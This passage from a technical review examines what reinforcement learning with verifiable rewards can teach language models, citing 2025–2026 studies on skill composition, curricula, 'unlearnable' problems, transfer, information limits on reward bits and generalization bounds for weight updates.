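| Reinforcement learning alone, up to 80 million tokens | Below 3% | Below 3% |
| Supervised warm-up on combined functions | About 40% | About 48% |
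| Warm-up, then reinforcement learning, 40 million tokens in total | About 50% | About 61% |

Without the warm-up, the model almost never succeeded, so there were few successes to reinforce. The disagreement between the other two studies may also stem from how often each model succeeded at the start. The table also shows that most of the final accuracy came from the supervised stage, while reinforcement learning added 10 to 13 points.

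Training a model on separate skills does not reliably teach it to combine them. *OMEGA* (2025) trained models on pairs of mathematical skills, leaving out any problem that needed both skills in a pair. The models often scored above 69% on the separate skills but in almost all cases failed to combine them. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) also found that training on separate skills did not reliably improve performance on combined tasks, although training on combined tasks did help with the separate skills.

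*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* seems to contradict both. It trained models only on single operations in four artificial algebraic systems, then tested them on two to five operations in a row. This training still produced the gain described earlier, making 22.6% of previously unsolved tasks solvable. The models had failed each of these tasks 128 times, and a task counted as solved only if the success rate reached 12.5%, so one lucky answer was not enough.

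The difference is probably due to the kind of combination involved. In the algebra tests, the model repeats one sort of operation in the order given, and its accuracy on the whole task was close to the product of its accuracies on the individual steps. It already knew how to chain operations and lacked only reliability. For example, a model with an accuracy of 0.3 per step would have a 73% chance of failing all 128 attempts at a five-step task, but a 91% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts. In *OMEGA*, by contrast, the model has to work out how two different skills fit together.

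The algebraic systems are also less new than they look. One adds letters as numbers modulo 26, so that A, C, Z plus B, B, C gives B, D, B. Its notation was unfamiliar, but a centuries-old cipher uses the same arithmetic.

Park, Kaur and Arora point out in *How does RL induce skill composition?* that researchers often confuse new combinations with longer problems. They use Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 3, 5 and 7 make 26 as 3 × 7 + 5. Solutions of the same length can have different structures. Both (a + b) × (c + d) and ((a + b) × c) + d use three operations, but the first multiplies two separate sums, while the second applies each operation to the previous result. An experimenter who tracks each structure separately can tell whether a model has learned a new way of combining operations or has only learned to carry out more of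 them.

### Skills the base model lacks

RLVR can't reinforce solutions that never appear in the model's rollouts. In *OMEGA*, accuracy after reinforcement learning stayed near zero in most settings on problems that required a different strategy from the training problems. In 2026 two groups overcame this limitation by adding outside information.

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, begin each round of training by sampling 256 attempts at every problem. They choose 20 problems near or just beyond the limit of what the model can solve, train it on a teacher's solutions to them, and then apply GRPO to problems in a suitable range of difficulty. After three rounds, this method had raised average pass@256 across five models by 9.8 points over the base models, while ordinary RLVR had lowered it by 0.5 points.

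The base models had failed all 256 attempts at 538 problems, counting a problem once for each model that failed it. Training on the curriculum made 226 of these solvable, but the trained models failed 38 problems that the base models had solved, leaving 350 unsolved.

The main control, ordinary RLVR, lacked both the teacher's solutions and the curriculum, so we can't tell from the comparison which of them mattered. Some of the base scores are also suspiciously low. A recent model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 solved no AIME 2024 problems on the first attempt and 17% within 256 attempts, whereas Wu and colleagues measured 53% on one attempt for an older and slightly smaller distilled model. A tight limit on response length could produce scores this low, and in that case the models may have improved partly by learning to finish within the limit.

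*Cog-DRIFT* (Chen, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) instead starts with easier versions of problems that a model failed 64 times. It presents each problem with four possible answers, then with ten, then with part of the answer filled in, and finally in its original form. If the answer is 101, the third version might show "1" followed by two blanks. A problem moves to the next version once the model gets it right half the time. The method doesn't need a teacher's solutions, but it gives away part of the answer.

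| Training | Qwen3-4B on the hard problems | Llama 3.2 3B on the hard problems |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| GRPO on the original problems | 6.4% | 0% |
| GRPO with easier versions first | 10.1% | 8.6% |

Llama's result is clearer because GRPO alone achieved nothing. Even without the easier versions, Qwen3-4B learned from problems it had "never" solved, perhaps because 64 attempts are too few to rule out occasional successes. The study describes its other five benchmarks as held out but not this one, so memorized answers may account for part of the gain.

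Qwen3-4B's pass@128 rose by 3.33 points on both AIME 2024 and AIME 2025. That is one more problem out of 30 on each test, too small a gain to show a wider range of abilities.

A problem can also seem unsolvable because it is faulty. Chen and colleagues started with 8,922 problems that Qwen3-4B had failed 64 times and kept only the 958 for which GPT-5.4's majority answer matched the recorded one. Some of the others were too hard for GPT-5.4 as well, but many were incomplete, referred to missing figures or had incorrect recorded answers.

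### Problems that seemed unlearnable

If RLVR works by sharpening, it should improve a model's accuracy on any problem the model sometimes gets right. In May 2026 Chen, He and Zhao reported an apparent exception, a group of hard problems on which models occasionally produced correct rollouts but hardly improved in training. They called these problems unlearnable. Gradients from different problems in the group had little in common, which led them to suggest a fault in how the model represents these problems.

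In September 2026, Chakma, Sakib and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* with Qwen2.5-0.5B, 1,023 MATH problems and five training runs. The model did improve on the "unlearnable" problems. Its average reward on them rose by 0.042 per 100 steps, roughly a third of the rate for hard but learnable problems (0.112). The rate for easy problems was 0.380.

It was much less clear which problems belonged in the group. The original rule excluded a problem if any of the five runs had produced no reward for it, which left 74 problems. A rule that excluded a problem only if all five runs had produced no reward for it left 228. The original rule removed 218 problems for lack of reward, and the model later solved 116 of them at least once in 128 attempts at each.

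Most of the disagreement between runs came from sampling. Chakma and colleagues measured the agreement between two sets of hard problems by dividing the number of problems in both by the number in either. Two evaluations of the same model with 32 rollouts agreed at 0.80, hardly better than the 0.75 between separately trained models. They predict that agreement would fall to 0.63 with the usual eight rollouts, and that reaching 0.90 would take about 242 rollouts. A trainer who uses eight rollouts to decide which problems are too hard will often get a different set if they repeat the evaluation.

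The evidence from gradients also weakened. In the original comparison, the gradients of easy problems were 2.3 times as similar to one another as those of the "unlearnable" problems. But a problem with few correct rollouts has a noisier average gradient, which makes it look less similar to others. Using the same number of correct rollouts for every problem reduced the ratio to 1.5. Only the less difficult "unlearnable" problems had enough correct rollouts to be included, so the corrected ratio doesn't describe the whole group.

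Hard problems produce groups with both right and wrong rollouts less often, so they contribute to fewer updates. This does not fully explain why the model learns them slowly, because 35 of 156 hard problems contributed at least as often as the average learnable problem and still improved slowly. Some of their correct answers may come from chains of thought from which the model learns little. Chakma and colleagues could not check this because they had not stored the text. These results come from one very small model, with responses limited to 1,024 tokens in training.

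### Transfer to other domains

Yuan and colleagues report that a model that learned to combine string functions also became better at combining skills in a second task, even though it had not practised those combinations with reinforcement learning. This worked only if the model had already learned the second task's basic skills. The model evidently carried over a way of using skills, which is a much narrower claim than saying that RLVR supplies knowledge of a new field.

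Chen, Prasad and colleagues trained only on mathematics but also tested graduate-level science and questions about dates. Qwen3-4B rose from 24% to 36% on the science questions and Llama from 15% to 23%. Llama also gained 8 points on dates, while Qwen3-4B gained only 1. Such science questions normally come with four options, so practice at choosing between answers may have helped. GRPO on the original mathematics problems also raised Qwen3-4B's science score, to 32%, but it lowered Llama's to 12%.

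### What the proofs of 2026 add

AI systems refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, proved that VP ≠ VNP and found the attack on structured lattices. They could not have copied these results from their training data, because nobody had found them before. Whole AI systems can therefore go beyond what people have written down. At the least, they can combine known ideas into arguments that experts had not found.

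These results compare a system with human knowledge, but the dispute about RLVR is over whether a trained model goes beyond its own base model. Besides RLVR, a larger base model, supervised training on written reasoning, tools, longer chains of thought or more attempts may have helped a system prove a theorem. To isolate the effect of RLVR, a laboratory would have to give the base model and the trained model the same problem, tools and amount of computation. OpenAI and Anthropic do not appear to have published such a comparison.

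The number of attempts matters especially in mathematics, because a proof checker can reject the failures. If one attempt in a million produces a valid proof, a million attempts will find one about 63% of the time. A system that makes this many attempts operates at a very large k, where Yue and colleagues found that base models did relatively well.

But sharpening can also determine whether a search is feasible. Suppose the base model would find the proof once in a trillion attempts and RLVR raised this to once in a million. The base model could already write the proof in principle, but it would have only a one-in-a-million chance of finding it in a million attempts.

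## How far the functions learnable by RLVR can be bounded

Experiments show what particular training runs achieved. To work out in advance what no run of RLVR can achieve, theorists first have to choose a measure of complexity, and different measures often give different answers.

### Short rules, long computations

A function's description length is the number of bits in the shortest program that computes it. Its running time is the number of operations the program performs, and its serial depth is the number that must happen one after another. Its difficulty of discovery is the amount of computation needed to find it from the available feedback.

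| Function | Description length | Running time | Serial depth | Discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity of a hidden subset of 50 bits | About 50 bits | Short | Constant, with threshold gates | Easy by elimination, hard for ordinary gradient training |
| Pseudorandom function with a 128-bit key | The key and a short recipe | Short | Modest | Infeasible |
| Random table on 20 bits | 1,048,576 bits | One lookup | Constant | Needs nearly the whole table |
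| Order of five objects after n moves | Short | Proportional to n | Grows with log n if TC0 and NC1 differ | Easy with written steps |

These measures can differ greatly, as they do in Go. Its rules fit on a page, and a short program could play perfectly by searching every possible game, but no computer could finish the search. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned strong play from the rules by playing against itself, which took a great deal of computation. The trained network is large, but it evaluates a position quickly.

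*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) discusses the same puzzle for chess. AlphaZero's weights take up megabytes, but their description length is small because a short training program, given only the rules, can recreate them. Description length without a time limit is therefore a poor measure of what training has achieved. Finzi and colleagues instead consider only programs that run within a given time. Among these, they find the program that minimizes the sum of its own length and the length of the data encoded with it, and they use that program's length as their measure.

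A shorter program may be enough if it has more time to run. In one experiment, transformers predicted the state of a cellular automaton, a row of cells that changes repeatedly according to a simple rule. Models that predicted the final state directly had to learn more and more patterns. Above a certain amount of computation, models that wrote out the intermediate states did better and had a much shorter description, probably because they applied the rule one step at a time.

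### The limit from computation

If the number and length of the rollouts are polynomial and the checker is fast, RLVR training is a polynomial-time algorithm, even counting the time spent on chains of thought. RLVR then can't learn a class of functions that no polynomial-time algorithm can learn, such as those with a hidden cryptographic key.

This argument assumes that pseudorandom functions exist, that the base model has no information about the key, and that the checker scores only final answers. Choosing which answers to try doesn't help the model, because anyone who can query the function can compute the rewards, and the definition of a pseudorandom function already allows such queries.

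The limit applies to a class of functions, because for any single function there is a fast algorithm with the answer built in. The base model may be close to such an algorithm.

Papazov and colleagues point to another limit that follows from Gold's theorem. The theorem still holds when the learner chooses its inputs, so without a helpful curriculum, reinforcement learning that rewards only correct outputs cannot identify every computable function. But this limit concerns programs of unlimited size, so it does not restrict what a network of fixed size and precision can learn.

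### How many bits the rewards carry

A reward of 0 or 1 carries at most one bit of information, and less if the result is predictable. If a rollout succeeds with probability p, its reward carries at most

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026) uses this formula to compare groups of eight rollouts. A group with four successes carries up to 1 bit per rollout, while a group with one success carries about 0.54.

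| Success rate | Bits per rollout, at most | Bits from a million rollouts, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1 | 1,000,000 |
| 1 in 8 | 0.54 | about 544,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.081 | about 81,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.0114 | about 11,400 |
| 1 in a million | 0.00002 | about 21 |

At a success rate of 0.001, a million rollouts contain about 1,000 successes. Each success carries about 10 bits because it is rare, and each failure carries about 0.0014 bits. The total is about 11,400 bits, or 1.4 kilobytes.

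Training computes the final weights from the base model, the prompts, random numbers and the rewards. If only the rewards depend on the target function, the weights cannot contain more information about the target than the rewards do. This follows from the data processing inequality, a theorem that processing a message cannot add information about its source.

Suppose the target is a random table that assigns one of 1,000 possible answers to each of a million questions. The table holds about 10 million bits. A model that guesses once at every question gets about 1,000 right and rules out one wrong answer for each of the others. No training method could recover the rest of the table from those rewards.

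Some skills do require information of this kind. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) studies an environment with n states and m actions in which every set of transition rules is equally likely. It proves that a deterministic optimal policy contains exactly n log₂ m bits of information about the environment, which is 2,000 bits for 1,000 states and four actions. At a success rate of 0.001, a learner with no other source of information would need at least 175,000 rollouts to acquire those 2,000 bits.

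### Skill without new information

The information limit doesn't apply to Go in this way because the learner already has the rules. The moves of a game determine who won, so the result contains no new information about the rules. The learner could have computed the result but hadn't. Proof checking is similar, since the axioms and the proof determine the verdict. A million such verdicts may carry only 11,400 bits, but the model can still become much better at proofs because its skill comes from computation.

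Computation can effectively create information for an observer with limited time. For example, a pseudorandom generator can expand a 128-bit key into a million bits. An observer with unlimited time would find only 128 bits of information in them, but Finzi and colleagues prove that a polynomial-time observer can hardly compress such a sequence. But that information is useless to learn because it looks like noise.

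Finzi and colleagues trained language models to predict three cellular automata 48 steps ahead. The models quickly mastered one, made no progress on another, and kept improving on the third with more computation. All three had equally short rules and ran for the same number of steps, so neither factor determines how much there is to learn. The experiments used next-token training, so they don't show how much of the automata's structure a model could learn from a reward for its final answer.

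In practice, the model also gets information from sources other than the rewards. Prompts contain facts and definitions, and an agent's rollouts include text from files and web pages. The base model supplies far more. If it already writes a good response once in 1,000 attempts, about 10 bits are enough to pick that response out. Finding it takes about 1,000 rollouts, whose rewards carry at most 11.4 bits in total, close to the 10 bits needed. One habit, such as checking each answer, may also improve thousands of responses.

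### The dispute over reward bits

In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), Toby Ord uses the bit count to argue that RLVR is inefficient. He estimates that each token late in pretraining provides about 3 bits, while a reward provides at most 1 bit after the model has generated 10,000 tokens or more. For long tasks, he estimates that pretraining provides around a million times more information per unit of computation. He suspects that reinforcement learning therefore produces deep but narrow skills. He also notes that these figures are upper limits, that rewards for partial success could carry more bits, and that much of the information in internet text has little value.

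Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* tests a consequence of the argument. LoRA freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to each weight matrix, written as the product of two thin matrices. A run with about 10,000 mathematics problems and 32 attempts at each yields at most 320,000 reward bits. The smallest possible LoRA for the 8-billion-parameter model had 3 million trainable parameters, and it learned as well as full training did. This result fits the argument but tests it only weakly, because 3 million parameters at 16 bits each could store 150 times as much information as the rewards could supply.

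The blog post *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) objects that bits from different sources have different value. Every reward is about success at the task, whereas most of the information in pretraining is about how particular texts are worded. The post points out that training a model to imitate its own successes provides a signal at every token but works less well than reinforcement learning. Still, the post says rewards can teach only behavior that is relatively few bits away from the base model, which is why developers first train on text that resembles the intended tasks.

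The post goes too far in treating the reward as pure signal. With hidden parity, each reward carries a full bit, but REINFORCE makes almost no use of it. *Verification with Transfer* (2026) also distinguishes the information a learner receives from the information it can use. Counting bits can show when training must fail, but not that it will succeed.

### An update of a few kilobytes

*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) gives an indication of how many bits separate a trained model from its base model in practice, by compressing what training changed. The method restricts the update to a short list of numbers, which fixed random matrices expand into changes to the full weights.

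The purpose is to guarantee accuracy on new problems. In a simple version of such a guarantee, a model whose update takes C bits to describe and whose training set has m problems has a true accuracy that is lower than its training accuracy by at most

√((C ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2m)),

with probability at least 1 − δ. This is the earlier bound for finite classes in another form, with 2^C candidates. With 500,000 problems and δ = 0.05, a gap of at most 10 percentage points requires an update of about 14,400 bits, or 1.8 kilobytes.

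Bridgewater AIA Labs' *Provable Generalization Bounds for RLVR at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) reports results for Qwen3.5-4B in mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries. With updates of only a few kilobytes, the guaranteed accuracy was 9% to 51% above the base model's and within 6% to 11% of training accuracy. So a large part of what RLVR taught these models has a very short description, given the base model.

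But a small update can be hard to find. The researchers first trained a teacher model without a size limit, then trained the small update to match the teacher token by token. Training the small update directly with RLVR instead lowered the guarantee by about 15% on average. The guarantee covers only new problems from the same distribution, and it puts no upper limit on what a different update could achieve.

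### Weak signals from self-written chains

The earlier limits on gradient training assumed a fixed set of examples, whereas in RLVR the model generates its own chains. For hidden parity, this makes surprisingly little difference. Let the answer be +1 or −1, and let m(x) be the model's average answer to input x over all the chains it might write. The success rate on x is (1 + h_S(x) m(x))/2, where h_S is the parity of the hidden set S. The gradient of the average reward is therefore

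∇J = ½ E[h_S(x) ∇m(x)].

This is again a correlation with a parity, and the squared correlations for all 2^d hidden sets add up to a fixed total, so the squared length of the gradient, averaged over the hidden sets, is E[‖∇m(x)‖²]/(4 × 2^d). For 50 bits, with E[‖∇m(x)‖²] equal to 1, the gradient is typically no longer than 1.5 × 10⁻⁸. The chains affect m, but no way of writing them makes the gradient large for more than a few hidden sets. The same is true for a pretrained model, as long as its weights don't depend on the hidden set.

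The calculation assumes uniformly random prompts and exact averages. Real training departs from both assumptions in ways that might help. Trainers drop prompts the model always solves or always fails, so the choice of prompts depends on earlier rewards. Small batches reveal individual labels, which a specially designed network could use to perform elimination. No published theorem appears to give a comparable limit for the methods developers use on pretrained language models.

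The limits also depend on where the learner can start generating. *The Role of Generator Access in Autoregressive Post-Training* (2026) constructs problems that require only one reward check if the learner can continue from any prefix it chooses. If it can only sample complete responses from the beginning, as in ordinary GRPO, the number of checks required grows exponentially with response length.

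### A limit set by the base model

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu come closest to a general bound. They define the *likelihood quantile* Q(ε) as roughly the probability that the base model gives to the correct response on the problem at the boundary of its worst fraction ε. To reduce the error rate to ε, a variant of policy gradient needs on the order of

(1/Q(ε) + 1/ε) / γ²

reward checks, ignoring logarithms. The margin γ measures how clearly the ideal weights separate the correct next token from the others. In the worst case, every learner needs at least on the order of 1/(Q(ε) γ²) checks, even if it uses earlier results to choose which responses to try.

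Suppose a base model gives the correct response a probability of 1% on nine-tenths of the problems. On the other tenth, it guesses each of the response's 20 tokens from ten options. Reducing the error rate to 10% takes on the order of 100/γ² checks, while reducing it much further can take 10²⁰/γ². More pretraining on labelled examples can avoid this exponential number of checks, but Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu prove that, in the worst case, the base model's error rate is by then already about as low as the trainer wants.

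The theorem assumes that each problem has exactly one correct response, so it leaves out lucky guesses and different chains that lead to the same answer. It also assumes that training changes only the last layer, so it doesn't cover cases where training on easier problems helps with harder ones by changing the network's internal representations.

### Five measures compared

| Measure | What it is a property of | Can it be measured before training? | What it shows |
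|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum chain length | The function and the type of network | Known algorithms give upper limits, but proven lower limits are rare | A long enough chain is necessary to express the function, but not sufficient for learning |
| Statistical-query dimension | A class of functions and the distribution of inputs | Yes for mathematically defined classes, rarely for natural tasks | A small dimension is necessary for noisy, large-batch gradient training to learn most of the class, but not sufficient for a given network |
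| Globality degree | The function, the distribution of inputs and any intermediate steps | In principle, but the number of token combinations grows quickly | A constant degree is conjectured to be necessary and sufficient from random weights, with only a special case proved |
| Coverage | The base model and the problems | By sampling, unless success is too rare | Good coverage is necessary and sufficient under the assumptions of Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, but a curriculum can improve it |
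| Task-advantage ratio | The current model, the problems and the checker | Only if the correct steps are known, and it changes during training | A sufficient advantage at every step throughout training is enough, but not always necessary |

Statistical-query dimension and globality don't account for what a model learned in pretraining. Coverage does, but measuring it can take many attempts. For example, ruling out a success rate above one in a million takes about three million failed attempts.

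The task-advantage ratio comes closest to describing how training proceeds. In the proof by Barzilai and colleagues, an update that raises the correct token's score by at least β relative to every other token divides the odds against the correct choice by at least e^β. If the odds start at 99 to 1 against, about 4.6/β such updates are enough to make them even. But this guarantee holds only if the advantage lasts, and measuring it at the start can't show that it will.

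### Worst cases and natural tasks

Worst-case theorems show that a class contains hard functions, often using one chosen at random, but natural tasks are not chosen at random. Someone who sets a parity problem on 50 bits is far more likely to ask about all the bits, or the first ten, than about an arbitrary subset. People also tend to write problems that people can solve, and base models have been trained on many of the solutions. So the assumption that the target is independent of the base model usually fails.

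This weakens predictions of failure, but it doesn't show that natural tasks are easy. A mathematical problem may need an idea that appears nowhere in the training data, and none of the five measures can reliably detect this in advance.

Forecasters want a bound because they have to extrapolate from a few training runs. Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* uses OpenAI's benchmark results to estimate that matching the gain from 100 times as much inference compute takes 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning compute. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) argues in response that the data on reinforcement learning are thin and that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls quickly. Counting the bits in each reward can't settle this disagreement. If each reward carried less information by a constant factor, every gain would take more training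 by the same factor, but the training needed for each further gain would not necessarily rise any faster.

Safety researchers would use a bound to judge whether training could give a model a dangerous ability and whether it will reliably teach the behaviour they intend. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, aims to predict harmful tendencies early enough to intervene. It also notes that some proposed safety guarantees hold only if training gets close enough to an equilibrium, and lists the way data changes during reinforcement learning as an open problem. A theorem that training cannot teach a model most functions in a class would give little reassurance about a particular dangerous skill.

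### What the missing theorem would say

Fix a base model π₀, a distribution D of training problems, a checker r, and an update rule that sees only complete rollouts of at most T tokens and their final rewards. Let N be the number of rollouts needed before the trained model, with probability at least 1 − δ, has an error rate of at most ε on a given set of test problems. A satisfactory theorem would define a number M and prove that

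M/q ≤ N ≤ qM,

where q is a polynomial in T, 1/ε and log(1/δ). If no amount of training is enough, M would be infinite.

M would have to depend on the actual base model and target, not on an average over a class, and on the whole mixture of training problems, since easy problems can make hard ones learnable. The lower limit needs a fixed update rule, or a family of rules chosen before the target, because for any target some rule outputs the right weights immediately. Finally, researchers would have to be able to estimate M with far fewer than N rollouts, because otherwise training the model would be the quickest way to find out whether training works.

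Estimating M with little compute may be impossible in general. A million rollouts are too few to distinguish a success rate of one in a trillion from zero, yet training on easier problems might raise the one-in-a-trillion rate to nearly 100%. A useful theorem may therefore have to cover only tasks where performance on easy versions predicts performance on hard ones. The lists of moves that Huang and colleagues studied are an example, because a model's accuracy per move, measured on short lists, helps predict when longer lists will start to provide a training signal.
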